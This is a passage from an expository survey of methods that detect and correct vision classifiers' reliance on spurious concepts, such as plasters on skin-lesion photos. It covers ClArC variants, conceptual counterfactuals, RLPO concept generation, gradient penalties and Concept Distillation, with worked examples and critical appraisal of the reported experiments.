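Here v · a is the position of the picture's activations along the artifact direction, and m is the average position of the clean pictures along that direction. The formula moves every picture's activations to position m and does not change their components at right angles to v.

Suppose a layer has two activations, the artifact direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and clean photographs have an average position of m = 1 along v. A photograph with a plaster has activations a = (3, 4). Its position along v is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which is 4 more than the clean average. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2) gives the corrected activations (0.6, 0.8), whose position along v is 1. A clean photograph with activations (1, 0.5) is already at position 1, so its activations stay the same.

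Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead pushes clean pictures towards the artifact, by replacing m with the average position of the pictures that have it. If that average is 5, the activations (0.6, 0.8) become (3, 4). During further training, A-ClArC applies this shift at random to pictures of every class. A plaster direction that used to appear only with harmless moles now appears with melanomas too, so it no longer helps to predict the label, and training can teach the later layers to rely on something else. A-ClArC freezes the layers up to the edit so that v keeps its meaning. This type of correction improved Pahde and colleagues' EfficientNet-B0, although its heat maps still highlighted the planted words.

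P-ClArC is cheap and easy to reverse, but the network has no opportunity to learn a better way of doing the task. For this reason, Anders and colleagues note that it suppresses an artifact without truly unlearning it, whereas A-ClArC lets the network adapt its weights through further training. (A later variant, RR-ClArC, works through a penalty during training.)

### Digits, everyday photographs and skin lesions

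The simplest test used coloured digits. All ten networks read about 99% of ordinary test digits correctly, but when every test digit had the suspect colour, the accuracy of some fell to 10%, the same as always giving one answer. Anders and colleagues then continued the training with the colour spread over all ten digits, and every network performed almost as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones. This supports the idea behind A-ClArC but not the use of CAVs, because the team coloured the pictures themselves.

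P-ClArC did use CAVs on the digits, and the team again added the test colours to the pictures. The corrected networks outperformed the originals when half or all of the test digits had the suspect colour. When the team projected out a random direction instead, accuracy dropped far below the original network's. This comparison is valuable because it shows that the gain depended on the direction, and because the team made the test pictures without the CAV.

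For ImageNet, the team fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on 100 classes with A-ClArC, and a second copy in the same way on unchanged data. In one set of runs, they pasted the artifacts into the pictures. When they added the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle to every test picture, the second copy's accuracy collapsed, while the A-ClArC network's accuracy recovered to about 50%. A watermark of Chinese characters from the class "carton" also produced a clear difference between the two networks. The garbage truck watermark produced almost no difference because it barely affected either network.

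Other artifacts, such as mannequin heads, are hard to paste into a picture convincingly, so Anders and colleagues used the artifact's CAV to alter the test activations instead. A-ClArC then outperformed the second copy by a wide margin for all four artifacts they examined. The best layer for the edit was the input layer for the jigsaw pattern and a late layer for the mannequin head. But they used the same CAV for both the correction and the test, so the result would look good even if the CAV represented the wrong thing. This seems to have happened with "ocarina", a small wind instrument. Accuracy on the altered activations rose, but the heat maps showed that the network had not reduced its use of the coloured pattern that the CAV was supposed to represent.

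The problem is more serious for P-ClArC, because its projection mathematically must cancel any shift along v. Adding 10 units of v to the activations (3, 4) gives (9, 12), at position 15. The projection then subtracts 14 units and returns (0.6, 0.8), the same result as without the shift. Projecting along any other direction would also cancel shifts along that direction, whether or not it was meaningful.

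The skin lesion experiment used the ISIC 2019 collection, in which colourful plasters appear only next to common moles, which are harmless. A VGG-16 network trained on this collection was 82.15% accurate. Before any alteration, it gave an average probability of 0.97 to the correct label and 0.51 to "mole". The two overlap because "mole" is often the correct label. Anders and colleagues then added the plaster CAV to every picture's activations at one of three layers and applied P-ClArC.

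| Layer | Correct label, CAV added | "Mole", CAV added | Correct label, after P-ClArC | "Mole", after P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The two columns for the added CAV are informative. At layers 4 and 10, the direction pushes the network towards "mole", as a plaster should. At the input layer it lowers both probabilities, so there the CAV does not represent anything typical of moles. Yet P-ClArC also restores most of the original output at the input layer, which confirms that recovery alone is poor evidence. (It is not perfect there, probably because the team mixed the CAV with the original activations instead of simply adding it.)

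Photographs with real plasters provide better evidence. After the correction at layer 10, the heat maps showed less weight on the plaster and more on the mole, whereas the correction at layer 4 sometimes reduced the weight on the mole too. However, the team shows only three photographs, and the probabilities come from the training images. The experiment does not show that P-ClArC improves the network's diagnosis of lesions. Anders and colleagues do not expect it to, and suggest using it to estimate how well a network would perform without the artifact.

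### Searching for the change that would correct a mistake

ClArC starts from a whole class of pictures, but an engineer may want to know why the network labelled a single photograph of a dog "cat". In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) search for a mix of concepts that would correct the mistake if added to the activations. A counterfactual describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

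The method needs a bank of CAVs, which Abid and colleagues trained for 170 concepts, including objects, textures, settings and qualities such as blur. They kept the 168 whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on new pictures. Each CAV, rescaled so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept in the reference pictures, becomes a vector u. The method then looks for amounts w that minimise

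error(a + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …) + 0.1 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) + 0.01 × ‖w‖

The first term is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The second adds a penalty for each concept used, which favours explanations with few concepts. The third is the length of the vector of amounts, which discourages large changes. The search starts from the photograph's activations and adjusts the amounts by gradient descent. A large positive amount for snow means that adding snow would help correct the mistake.

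Limits on how much of each concept the method can add or remove keep the search realistic. The method cannot add a concept that the concept's classifier already detects in the photograph, or remove one that is absent. It also cannot go beyond the range in the reference pictures. For example, if the snowiest reference picture lies 4 units on the snowy side of the classifier's boundary and the photograph lies 2 units on the other side, the amount of snow can be at most (4 + 2) / 4 = 1.5. Without these limits, the method sometimes suggested adding water to a photograph that already showed water.

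To test the method, Abid and colleagues planted one fault in each of 20 networks. Each network learned to distinguish five animals from 750 photographs in which one animal always appeared with the same concept, such as dogs with snow. The network trained on dogs with snow recognised 76% of new dogs with snow and 12% of those without. The team collected 50 such mistakes per network and checked whether the method ranked the planted concept among its top three. It did so for 95% of the mistakes on average, compared with 2% expected from random choice.

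The team also ran the method on a control network trained on the same animals in mixed settings, where the planted concept appeared among the top three only 4% of the time. The method was therefore mostly responding to the fault rather than to the photographs. But on the control network, "water" still appeared for 66% of the birds and "horse" for 50% of the dogs, so the faulty networks' high scores for those two pairs are weaker evidence.

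The size of the step made a large difference. Ranking concepts by TCAV's sensitivity for the individual photograph found the planted concept in 0.3% of cases, while ranking them by the effect of adding one full unit of each concept, one at a time, found it in 91%. However, the setting favoured the method, because Abid and colleagues had trained only the last layer of each network and made their edits just before it. The concepts therefore had the same directions in all 20 networks and affected the scores through a single linear layer.

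The method can name only concepts in its bank. When the researchers removed "snow" from the bank, the highest-ranked concepts for the dogs were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. When they removed "bed", the highest-ranked were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, which is a much better hint. In most scenarios, the method still found the planted correlation when as few as about 20% of the animal's training pictures showed the companion.

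Abid and colleagues also tested two medical networks whose faults they had not planted. One classified skin conditions, and its training photographs of allergic contact dermatitis included 259 of the lightest skin but only 24 of the darkest. For 23 of its 24 mistakes on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most. The other network detected collapsed lungs and was trained only on frontal X-rays. For all 150 of its mistakes on X-rays taken from the side, "lateral view" ranked first. Both explanations fit what is known about the training data, and clinicians found them plausible. But every image in each group had the concept in question, and the team did not report how often the method wrongly identifies dark skin or a lateral view as the cause when the network's predictions don't depend on it. The team also did not retrain either network to see whether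 the mistakes would disappear.

### Where editing activations goes wrong

P-ClArC assumes that clean pictures all have about the same position along the artifact direction. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Reactive Model Correction*, using the ISIC lesions and an artifact that looks like the reflection of a bright lamp. Clean pictures varied considerably along its direction, and those with pale skin or white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis, scored high. In the two-activation example, a clean photograph of pale skin might have activations (1.8, 2.4), at position 3. P-ClArC moves it to (0.6, 0.8), where the photograph with the plaster also ended up, so the later layers receive the same input for both.

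Projecting out concepts can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. When Bareeva and colleagues projected out three artifacts at once (plasters, pen marks and reflections), accuracy on clean lesions fell in all three networks they tried.

| Network | Original | P-ClArC | Correction only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

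EfficientNet-B0's F1 score, which here gives rare and common conditions equal weight, fell from 82.0 to 8.5, and its accuracy was 51.5%. A network that gave every lesion the most common label would get about the same scores. Anders and colleagues had seen almost no change on unaltered pictures, but they suppressed one artifact at a time.

The last column gives the results of reactive ClArC, Bareeva and colleagues' remedy. It applies the projection only if the network predicts a class associated with the artifact and a separate classifier detects the artifact in the picture. This also helps when a feature is spurious for one class and legitimate for another. If a network recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over, suppressing stripes everywhere would make it worse at recognising zebras. However, in pictures with the artifact, the projection still removes whatever else shares the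 artifact's direction, and the detector can miss the artifact. On lesions that all had an added reflection, VGG-16 was 20.1% accurate without correction, 56.8% with ordinary P-ClArC and only 27.4% with the reactive version.

Shared directions also caused problems when Anders and colleagues tried to stop a network from using shirt collars to classify faces as male. The collar direction responded to uncovered ears too, which often appear in the same photographs, and the correction treated a pearl necklace as a collar. At the last layer they tried, the projection corrected 3.1% of the women whom the network had misclassified but made it misclassify 0.9% of those it had classified correctly. If the network's overall accuracy of 94% held for women, the correction would fix about 2 errors per 1,000 women and introduce about 8.

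An edit along one direction can also leave much of the concept in place. Bareeva and colleagues added reflections to pictures and compared the resulting change in activations with their best reflection direction, finding an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For a picture with that similarity, projecting out the direction would leave √(1 − 0.62²), or about 78%, of the change's length, and later layers could still respond to it. In another experiment, they added a green box to pictures of synthetic birds and trained networks to give one particular answer whenever it appeared. When they applied P-ClArC to VGG-16, accuracy on pictures with the box fell from 27.3% to zero. The heat maps alone would have suggested a partial success, because the share that fell on the box dropped from 22.7% to 11.8%.

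Sometimes a single direction would not be enough to change a concept. Pfau and colleagues found that blending zigzags into a T-shirt moved the activations in directions that differed a lot from picture to picture, and Robust CAV worked on the clothing images at only two of the layers they tested. Changing the contrast moved the activations more uniformly in the later layers. The hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays is likely to be similarly difficult to change, since it can be identified from almost any part of the image.

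Finally, an edit can produce activations that no real picture would. Suppose a photograph has activations (4, 2), which puts it at position 4 along v = (0.6, 0.8). P-ClArC subtracts 3 units along v and returns (2.2, −0.4). If the layer normally replaces negative values with zero, the later layers have never received a value of −0.4, so they haven't been trained to handle it. Larger steps make this more likely. If the zebra score drops after a large step away from stripes, the network might rely on stripes, or the step might only have disrupted its calculations.

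Pfau and colleagues suggest choosing a step that changes the class probability by between 0.001 and 0.1. Abid and colleagues' limits serve the same purpose, but they apply to each concept separately, so several permitted changes can still add up to an unrealistic combination, especially when the CAVs overlap. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions helps distinguish between the two explanations. If these pushes lower the zebra score just as much, the drop is not evidence that the network uses stripes.

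## Fine-tuning on images of the concepts an explanation names

An engineer who wants a more lasting change than steering can fine-tune the network on pictures of the concepts it ought to use. Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, tried this on a network that recognises tigers. They identified its concepts with a new explanation method, fine-tuned the network on 100 generated tiger pictures and ran the method again. They used TCAV both to select the concepts and to measure the result, so the new scores, which suggested success, were not an independent test of the fine-tuning.

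### Generating pictures that raise the TCAV score

Methods that crop concept images from a class's own photographs tend to explain "zebra" with a patch of zebra. Taparia and colleagues instead make new images with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. Their method, reinforcement learning-based preference optimisation (RLPO), has six steps.

1. Cut photographs of the class into patches and ask a question-answering model about each patch's patterns, colours, textures, shapes and background.
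2. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates from the answers, and keep the 20 that best match the class photographs. These are the seed prompts, such as "stripes" or "mud".
3. Pick a seed prompt and generate ten pictures from it. A small reinforcement learning network makes the choice, learning by trial and error which prompts bring a high reward.
4. Split the ten pictures at random into two groups of five and compute a TCAV score for each group.
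5. If neither group scores above 0.7, adjust the generator so that its pictures become more like those in the better group.
6. Set the reward to the better group's score multiplied by a factor that rises from 0.1 to 1 as the search proceeds, then return to step 3.

Suppose the prompt is "stripes" and the two groups of pictures score 0.4 and 0.6 early in the search. The reward is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the generator shifts towards the pictures that scored 0.6. The generator, Stable Diffusion, makes a picture by removing noise in stages. The adjustment trains only a small set of added weights, making the generator better at recovering the preferred pictures from noise and worse at recovering the others.

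The threshold of 0.7 is meant to stop the generator from simply drawing the class. When the researchers applied RLPO to the seed prompt "zoo" for the class "tiger", the pictures looked more like an animal after 10 steps, had more stripes after 20 and had a tiger's colours after 30. Eventually they showed tigers, and the GoogLeNet image classifier's label for them had changed from "oxcart" to "tiger". Taparia and colleagues present these stages as explanations at different levels of abstraction, although they can't yet choose a threshold that gives a particular level.

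The "zoo" example also shows that a search for high scores can succeed by adding bits of tiger to a picture, whatever the seed prompt means. Chance can also produce a high score, because each group contains only five pictures from the same prompt and the search always favours the highest score. Nicolson and colleagues compared scores with those of random concepts, but none of the six steps does this.

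The researchers argue that generated concepts cover at least as much of what a network has learned as concepts that people suggest or that other methods cut from photographs. Their proof assumes that the generator can produce all of those concepts. But the search starts from 20 phrases describing what is visible in photographs of the class, so it is unlikely to find a concept as diffuse as which hospital produced an X-ray.

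### What the high scores establish

Taparia and colleagues checked whether TCAV scores for stripes and dots stayed the same over five runs with different random seeds. The standard deviation reached 0.54 in one case with the usual classifier, but was always 0.00 with logistic regression, which they adopted. A standard deviation of zero suggests that every run used the same pictures. If so, the check doesn't measure how much the score would change with a new set of random photographs.

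Each concept's score is listed beside a score for the random pictures. Each pair adds up to 1, as it would if the "random" direction were the concept direction reversed, so the random score isn't a separate control. At one layer of a ResNet-50, for example, dots scored 0 and the random pictures scored 1.

The choice of layer creates a further problem for three of the four networks in the main tests (InceptionV3, ViT and Swin). Only linear operations follow the layer the team chose, so a single CAV must score exactly 0 or 1. The scores Taparia and colleagues list for InceptionV3 and ViT are all 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, which is what an average over five CAVs would give. If so, 0.8 means that four of the five CAVs pointed towards the class, not that 80% of the photographs responded to the concept. The tiger experiment used an earlier layer of GoogLeNet, where this problem does not arise.

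The generated pictures look different from the class photographs. They scored 0.49 to 0.52 on a standard measure of image similarity to those photographs, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for concepts from three older methods. All of these concepts had a TCAV score of 1.0.

People also found the generated concepts surprising. Taparia and colleagues showed 50 participants ten photographs, each with one generated concept and one concept from an older method, and asked which of them a network might use. Participants without a computing background chose the older method's concept 93% of the time and the generated one 8% of the time. For computer science graduates, the figures were 90% and 35%. The researchers take this as evidence that people overlook much of what a network has learned. That conclusion depends on the TCAV scores being right, because participants were correct to reject any generated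 concept that the network does not use.

To link a concept to part of a photograph, the team used CLIPSeg, a separate network that marks the region most similar to a set of example pictures. In a zebra photograph, it marked the zebra for "stripes", the background for "running" (the example pictures for this concept showed trees) and the grass and soil for "mud". These maps show where a photograph contains something like mud. Because CLIPSeg makes them without using GoogLeNet, they would look the same for a classifier that ignored mud.

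In the deletion test, the team gradually deleted the region that CLIPSeg had marked for each concept and recorded the classifier's average accuracy. If the network needs the region, accuracy should fall quickly and leave a small area under the curve. In a workshop version of the study, Taparia and colleagues report areas of 1.265, 2.525 and 2.905 for the three zebra concepts, and write that "stripes" had the largest area and "mud" the smallest. Taken literally, this means that accuracy stayed highest when the stripes were deleted, which contradicts their conclusion that stripes matter most. They may have made a slip, because they say elsewhere that a lower area is better.

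Even with the order reversed, the test would be weak evidence about stripes. The region marked for "stripes" covers the whole zebra, so deleting it also removes the mane, the legs and the outline. A fall in accuracy would show that GoogLeNet relies on the animal being in the image, which could also be true of a network that had never learned to detect stripes.

### The tiger experiment

Three seed prompts were important for the class "tiger" in the original GoogLeNet. "Orange black and white" and "orange and black" each had a TCAV score of 0.66, and "blurry image" had 0.62. All three scores are below the 0.7 that Taparia and colleagues normally require of a meaningful concept. CLIPSeg marked the tiger for the two colour concepts and the background for "blurry image", and the team inferred that the network used both. In their conference slides, they make the stronger claim that foreground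 and background are equally important.

TCAV cannot support a claim of equal importance, because it ignores the size of the sensitivities. Even with scores of 0.66 and 0.62, the effect of the colours could be many times larger or smaller than that of the blur.

The researchers wanted the network to recognise tigers by the animal rather than the background, and cited a classifier that identified wolves by the snow around them as a warning. They used a different generator, Stable Diffusion 2, to make 100 tiger pictures related to the two colour concepts, and fine-tuned GoogLeNet on them. When they ran RLPO on the fine-tuned network, both colour concepts now scored 1.0 and "whiskers" appeared as a new concept. Accuracy was 65.6%, which they describe as similar to before.

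In the appendix, Taparia and colleagues conclude that the classifier now looks only at tiger pixels, not at the background. In the main text, they claim only that it focuses more on the tiger than on the background. Both claims are partly about the background, but they give no new score for "blurry image" in the text. An increase in the colour scores doesn't show that the classifier uses the background less, because a network can use one feature more without using another less.

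### Why a perfect score leaves the background open

For example, suppose a network's output is aF + bB, where F is the evidence from the tiger itself (the foreground) and B is the evidence from the background. The network classifies an image as "tiger" if the output is positive. An ordinary tiger photograph has F = 1 and B = 1. A photograph of a tiger in an unusual place, such as a car park, has F = 1 and B = −2. The original network has a = 1 and b = 1, and the other three rows of the table are possible results of fine-tuning.

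| a | b | TCAV score, tiger | TCAV score, background | Output, ordinary photograph | Output, car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 3.01 | 2.98 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 1 | 0 | 2.99 | 3.02 |

If fine-tuning raises a from 1 to 3 and leaves b at 1, the background has the same effect as before. Moving the tiger from its usual surroundings to the car park still lowers the output by 3. Both TCAV scores are still 1, since the output rises with both F and B. The network now recognises the tiger in the car park, but it would still fail on a less typical background with B = −4, because 3 − 4 = −1.

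A new score for "blurry image" would not show whether the network still depends on the background either. The background's score is 1, the maximum, when b = 0.01 and 0 when b = −0.01, although the background hardly matters in either case. The last column does distinguish a network that still depends on the background (b = 1) from these two, and measuring it requires only photographs of tigers in unusual places.

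Taparia and colleagues report no test on changed backgrounds. They could have pasted tigers onto other scenes and other animals onto jungle, then compared the two networks. They could also have adapted their own deletion test to remove the background from tiger photographs, and run it before and after fine-tuning. The accuracy of 65.6% can't replace such a test, because most tigers in ordinary test photographs are in their usual surroundings, and if the figure covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, tigers hardly affect it.

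### Other explanations for the new scores

The colour scores may have risen partly because the concept pictures changed. RLPO tunes its generator to the network being tested, so "orange black and white" can refer to different pictures before and after the network is fine-tuned. The increase from 0.66 to 1.0 could therefore reflect changes in both the network and the pictures. Scoring both networks with the same pictures would separate these effects, but the CAV would still have to be retrained for each network because fine-tuning can change what a direction represents.

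"Whiskers" may not be new, because RLPO had already produced an orange animal with stripes and whiskers in the "zoo" example, which also used GoogLeNet and the class "tiger". The search involves a good deal of chance, so repeated runs on the original network would show how often "whiskers" appears without fine-tuning.

New concepts can also appear after fine-tuning that targets no particular concept. In an earlier version of the study, Taparia and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet only to improve its accuracy, and used RLPO to list the concepts the model gained and lost. So a changed list is poor evidence that the choice of tiger pictures caused the change.

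The 100 pictures differed from the original training data in more than their link to the colour concepts: they were synthetic, and they all showed tigers. If the team used no other classes in the fine-tuning, the network could have reduced its training error by raising the tiger score for every image. The generator may also have drawn grass or trees behind the tigers, which would have reinforced the network's reliance on the background as well as the stripes.

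A control fine-tuning would help to rule these possibilities out, but the team reports none. They could have trained a second copy of GoogLeNet for just as long on 100 generated tigers whose prompts were unrelated to the colour concepts. If its colour scores had also risen to 1.0, the explanation would have contributed nothing to the result. Something similar happened with HINT, a visual question answering method, which improved about as much when Shrestha and colleagues trained it on random image regions as on relevant ones.

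### Gender and blond hair

A second application concerns a network that distinguishes blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Sagawa and colleagues had found that networks trained for this kind of task rely on gender. Taparia and colleagues used RLPO to generate a gender concept and found that female faces were more important to the classifier than male ones. This fits the known fault, so RLPO might have helped an engineer notice it.

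However, the researchers noticed that when RLPO targets a high-level concept such as gender, it starts to combine simpler ones, such as long hair and blond hair. A picture of a woman with long blond hair should raise the "blond" score even in a network that does not use gender. The higher score for female faces may therefore come from hair colour, which the network is supposed to use. To separate the effects of gender and hair, the researchers would need to compare female and male faces with the same hair. They describe this case as a way of understanding bias, and they did not repair the network.

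### Nineteen engineers

Taparia and colleagues also showed 19 machine learning engineers the concepts that RLPO had generated for "zebra" and asked which ones GoogLeNet would need, without revealing that all of them came from RLPO. Every engineer chose "stripes", some chose "mud", and most did not choose "running". The engineers then saw a zebra photograph with the region for each concept marked. Afterwards, 18 of the 19 agreed that the explanation helped them understand the network better, and 16 agreed that it gave them new insight.

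The survey measured what the engineers thought of the explanation, but did not test whether they had understood the network, for instance by asking them to predict how it would classify a picture of a zebra in a car park. Being told that trees matter for "zebra" would feel like an insight even if it were false, and the engineers had no way to check. The survey also did not compare RLPO with another explanation, so a plain heat map or a list of invented concepts might have earned similar approval.

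The engineers did not take part in any repair either. The researchers themselves decided that the tiger network should rely less on the background, but they did not report any tiger that the original network had missed because of this reliance.

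## Training objectives that move a network towards or away from a concept

Taparia and colleagues hoped that their tiger pictures would make GoogLeNet rely on the animal, but the training rewarded only correct labels. Other researchers include the explanation in the loss, the number that training minimizes. The loss then increases with both the network's errors and its response to a feature that someone has marked as unwanted. Training usually improves an explanation that is part of the loss, so the informative result is accuracy on inputs where the unwanted feature misleads the network.

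### Penalising the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, worked with training examples that carry marks on the parts that should not matter. For images, the loss is

loss = error + λ × (sum of squared gradients at the marked pixels)

The penalty uses the gradient of the sum of the classes' log-probabilities, and λ sets its weight. It shrinks the gradients of irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging those of relevant ones because nobody knows how large the relevant ones should be. Even the right pixels can have small gradients when a network is confident.

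One test of the penalty used a toy dataset of 5-by-5-pixel images. In one class, the four corners always had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Images in the other class broke both rules. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners, and penalising the corners produced one that used the top row. The switch required about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included marked images.

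The team then added a grey square to a random corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained normally scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same design on digits without squares. When the team marked the squares and penalised the network for relying on them, test accuracy returned to normal.

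Engineers usually choose a weight such as λ by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the error term, and found that a value ten times too large or too small made little difference. If nobody knows which inputs to mark, they train one network, mark the inputs where its gradients are largest, train a second network that has to avoid those inputs, and repeat the process. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks. One round was enough to restore normal accuracy on the digits, although some networks began to use the squares again by the last round.

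Marking the pixels that contain an unwanted feature helps only if the feature is confined to its own part of the image. The exposure of an X-ray, for example, affects every pixel, including those that show the disease.

### RR-ClArC: a penalty along a concept direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, moved the penalty from pixels to a concept direction. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), needs only a yes-or-no label for whether each example picture contains the artifact. It computes a direction v from these labels and fine-tunes the network with

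loss = ordinary loss + λ × (∇f(a) · v)²

where a stands for the picture's activations at the chosen layer and f for the output that the later layers compute from them. The expression in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV uses. Squaring it makes positive and negative sensitivities equally undesirable. Like A-ClArC, the method freezes the layers up to the chosen one.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the later layers compute the score for "mole" as 2a₁ + a₂, so the gradient is (2, 1) for every picture. If the plaster direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the penalty is 4. A plaster that moves a photograph's activations 4 units along v raises the score by 8.

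One training step works as follows. The rate of change of the penalty with respect to the two weights is 2 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). Suppose that the same rates for the ordinary loss are (−0.5, 0), so that raising the first weight would reduce errors on the training pictures. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the new weights are

2 − 0.1 × (−0.5 + 2.4) = 1.81

1 − 0.1 × (0 + 3.2) = 0.68

The sensitivity is now 1.81 × 0.6 + 0.68 × 0.8 = 1.63, and the plaster raises the score by 6.5 instead of 8. With λ = 0.01, the ordinary loss would dominate and the sensitivity would rise slightly, to 2.03. Even with λ = 1, the sensitivity would not reach zero. It would settle at 0.15 if the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed the same.

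A network with several classes has one sensitivity per class, and these can cancel out if they are added before squaring. If a plaster raises "mole" by 2 and lowers "melanoma" by 2, the penalty is zero even though the plaster affects both classes. RR-ClArC therefore gives each class's sensitivity a random sign for each picture before adding them. In this example, the penalty is then 0 half the time and 16 the other half, which averages 8, the sum of the two squares. An engineer can also apply the penalty to a single class.

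Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 networks with four datasets. They added artifacts to three of the datasets by brightening hand X-rays from one age band, hiding a text message in the least significant bits of some skin lesion photographs, and putting a timestamp on half the ImageNet photographs of tench, a type of fish. The fourth dataset, CelebA, already contained an artifact, because collars rarely appear with blond hair and the task was to predict hair colour. They fine-tuned every network for ten rounds, including the uncorrected ones, so the comparison controls for extra training. The table gives averages over the three network designs, calculated from the team's results.

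| Fine-tuning | Bright X-rays | Lesions with message | Timestamps | Collars | Ordinary pictures, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% | 51.5% | 49.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Pixel penalty | 49.1% | 57.5% | 55.9% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| P-ClArC | 61.1% | 46.2% | 59.6% | 60.1% | 69.5% |
| A-ClArC | 60.2% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.1% | 67.9% | 65.8% | 81.8% | 79.1% |

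RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on pictures with the artifact in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. In the other, it tied with P-ClArC, which projects the artifact out of the activations. Its lead over A-ClArC, which adds the artifact to activations during fine-tuning, ranged from 1 point for timestamps to 14 for brightness. The pixel penalty worked well for collars but barely helped with brightness, because the brightness mask had to cover the whole X-ray.

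The RR-ClArC paper reports that the method does not significantly hurt performance on clean pictures. This is fair for VGG-16, but EfficientNet-B0's score dropped from 84.2% to 78.7% on ordinary lesions and from 96.6% to 92.0% on ordinary faces. According to the paper, some loss is to be expected wherever the artifact's direction overlaps with useful features.

RR-ClArC usually brought the TCAV score closest to the neutral value of 0.5, but it penalises the sensitivities that TCAV counts, so the score is not an independent measure of its success. The score also doesn't track the networks' behaviour well. For EfficientNet-B0 and the timestamp, A-ClArC left the score at 0.90 and RR-ClArC lowered it to 0.56, yet the two networks were almost equally accurate on pictures with timestamps, at 69.9% and 70.8%.

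Comparing different directions under the same objective gives better evidence about the explanation. Adding the artifact to a picture changed VGG-16's activations in a way that had an overall similarity of more than 0.9 to the pattern-based CAV, but less than 0.6 to directions from ordinary classifiers. Using the pattern-based CAV in the penalty also gave the highest accuracy on pictures with the artifact. The success of the repair therefore depended on the direction, and not only on fine-tuning with a penalty.

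Digits like those in a timestamp help to identify a digital clock but not a tench. A-ClArC and P-ClArC clearly reduced VGG-16's accuracy on the classes that respond strongly to timestamps. RR-ClArC preserved that accuracy when it penalised only the class "tench", but not when it penalised every class.

RR-ClArC lengthened VGG-16's training by about 20%, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty, because it traces gradients back only to the chosen layer. Like the TCAV score, however, its penalty measures only the effect of tiny changes in the layer's activations, so a network could have a low penalty and still change its output when the artifact is completely removed.

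### Concept Distillation: borrowing the direction from another network

RR-ClArC computes its direction from the activations of the faulty network. If every zero in that network's training data was red, its activations may not separate "red" from "zero". *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) therefore defines the concept using a teacher, a larger network trained on more varied data. The teacher was DINO, which was trained on a large collection of images. The method has four steps.

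1. Run up to about 150 concept pictures, such as colour patches, and contrasting pictures through the teacher and the faulty network, called the student.
2. Train a small encoder to translate the teacher's activations for these pictures into the student's.
3. Train a linear classifier on the translated activations to get a CAV, v. Discard it if the classifier is less than 70% accurate.
4. Fine-tune the student with the ordinary loss plus λ × |cos(∇L, v)|, where ∇L is the gradient of a loss with respect to the activations.

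The cosine measures how closely the gradient ∇L lines up with the concept's direction v. To move a network towards a concept, Gupta and colleagues replace the penalty with 1 − |cos(∇L, v)|.

An advantage of using a cosine is that the network can't lower it just by shrinking the whole gradient. In the plaster example, halving both weights of the later layers would cut RR-ClArC's penalty from 4 to 1, although the plaster would matter just as much relative to everything else, while the cosine would stay at 0.89. The disadvantage is that a cosine can also fall when the network adds other features without becoming less sensitive to the unwanted one. If the gradient changes from (2, 1) to (10, −5), the sensitivity to the plaster is still 10 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.8 = 2, but the cosine drops to 0.18.

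The team's preferred version takes the gradient of a different loss. It groups the activations of each class into clusters, seven in the experiments, and uses the average squared distance between a picture's activations and the cluster centres. The gradient of this distance is twice the difference between the picture's activations and the average of the centres. The penalty therefore does not depend on the network's output, and it is small when pictures differ from their class average in ways unrelated to the concept. If every zero were equally red, the zeros would not differ along "red" and the penalty would be zero, even though red still gave the digit away, so only a test of the network's behaviour can show whether this version works.

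Gupta and colleagues ran such tests on three sets of handwritten digits and on photographs of faces. In the digit training data, the label could be predicted from the digit's colour, its texture or a grey patch at the edge. For the faces, the task was to identify gender, and the training photographs showed young women and old men, so age predicted the label. The test data reversed or randomised each of these links.

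| Test | Accuracy before | Student's own CAV | Teacher's CAV | TCAV score of the bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in reversed colours | 0.1% | 27.0% | 41.8% | 0.52, 0.21 |
| Digits with random patches | 52.8% | 87.5% | 98.6% | 0.57, 0.45 |
| Digits with random textures | 11.2% | 38.7% | 48.8% | 0.68, 0.43 |
| Old women and young men | 56.9% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 0.78, 0.13 |

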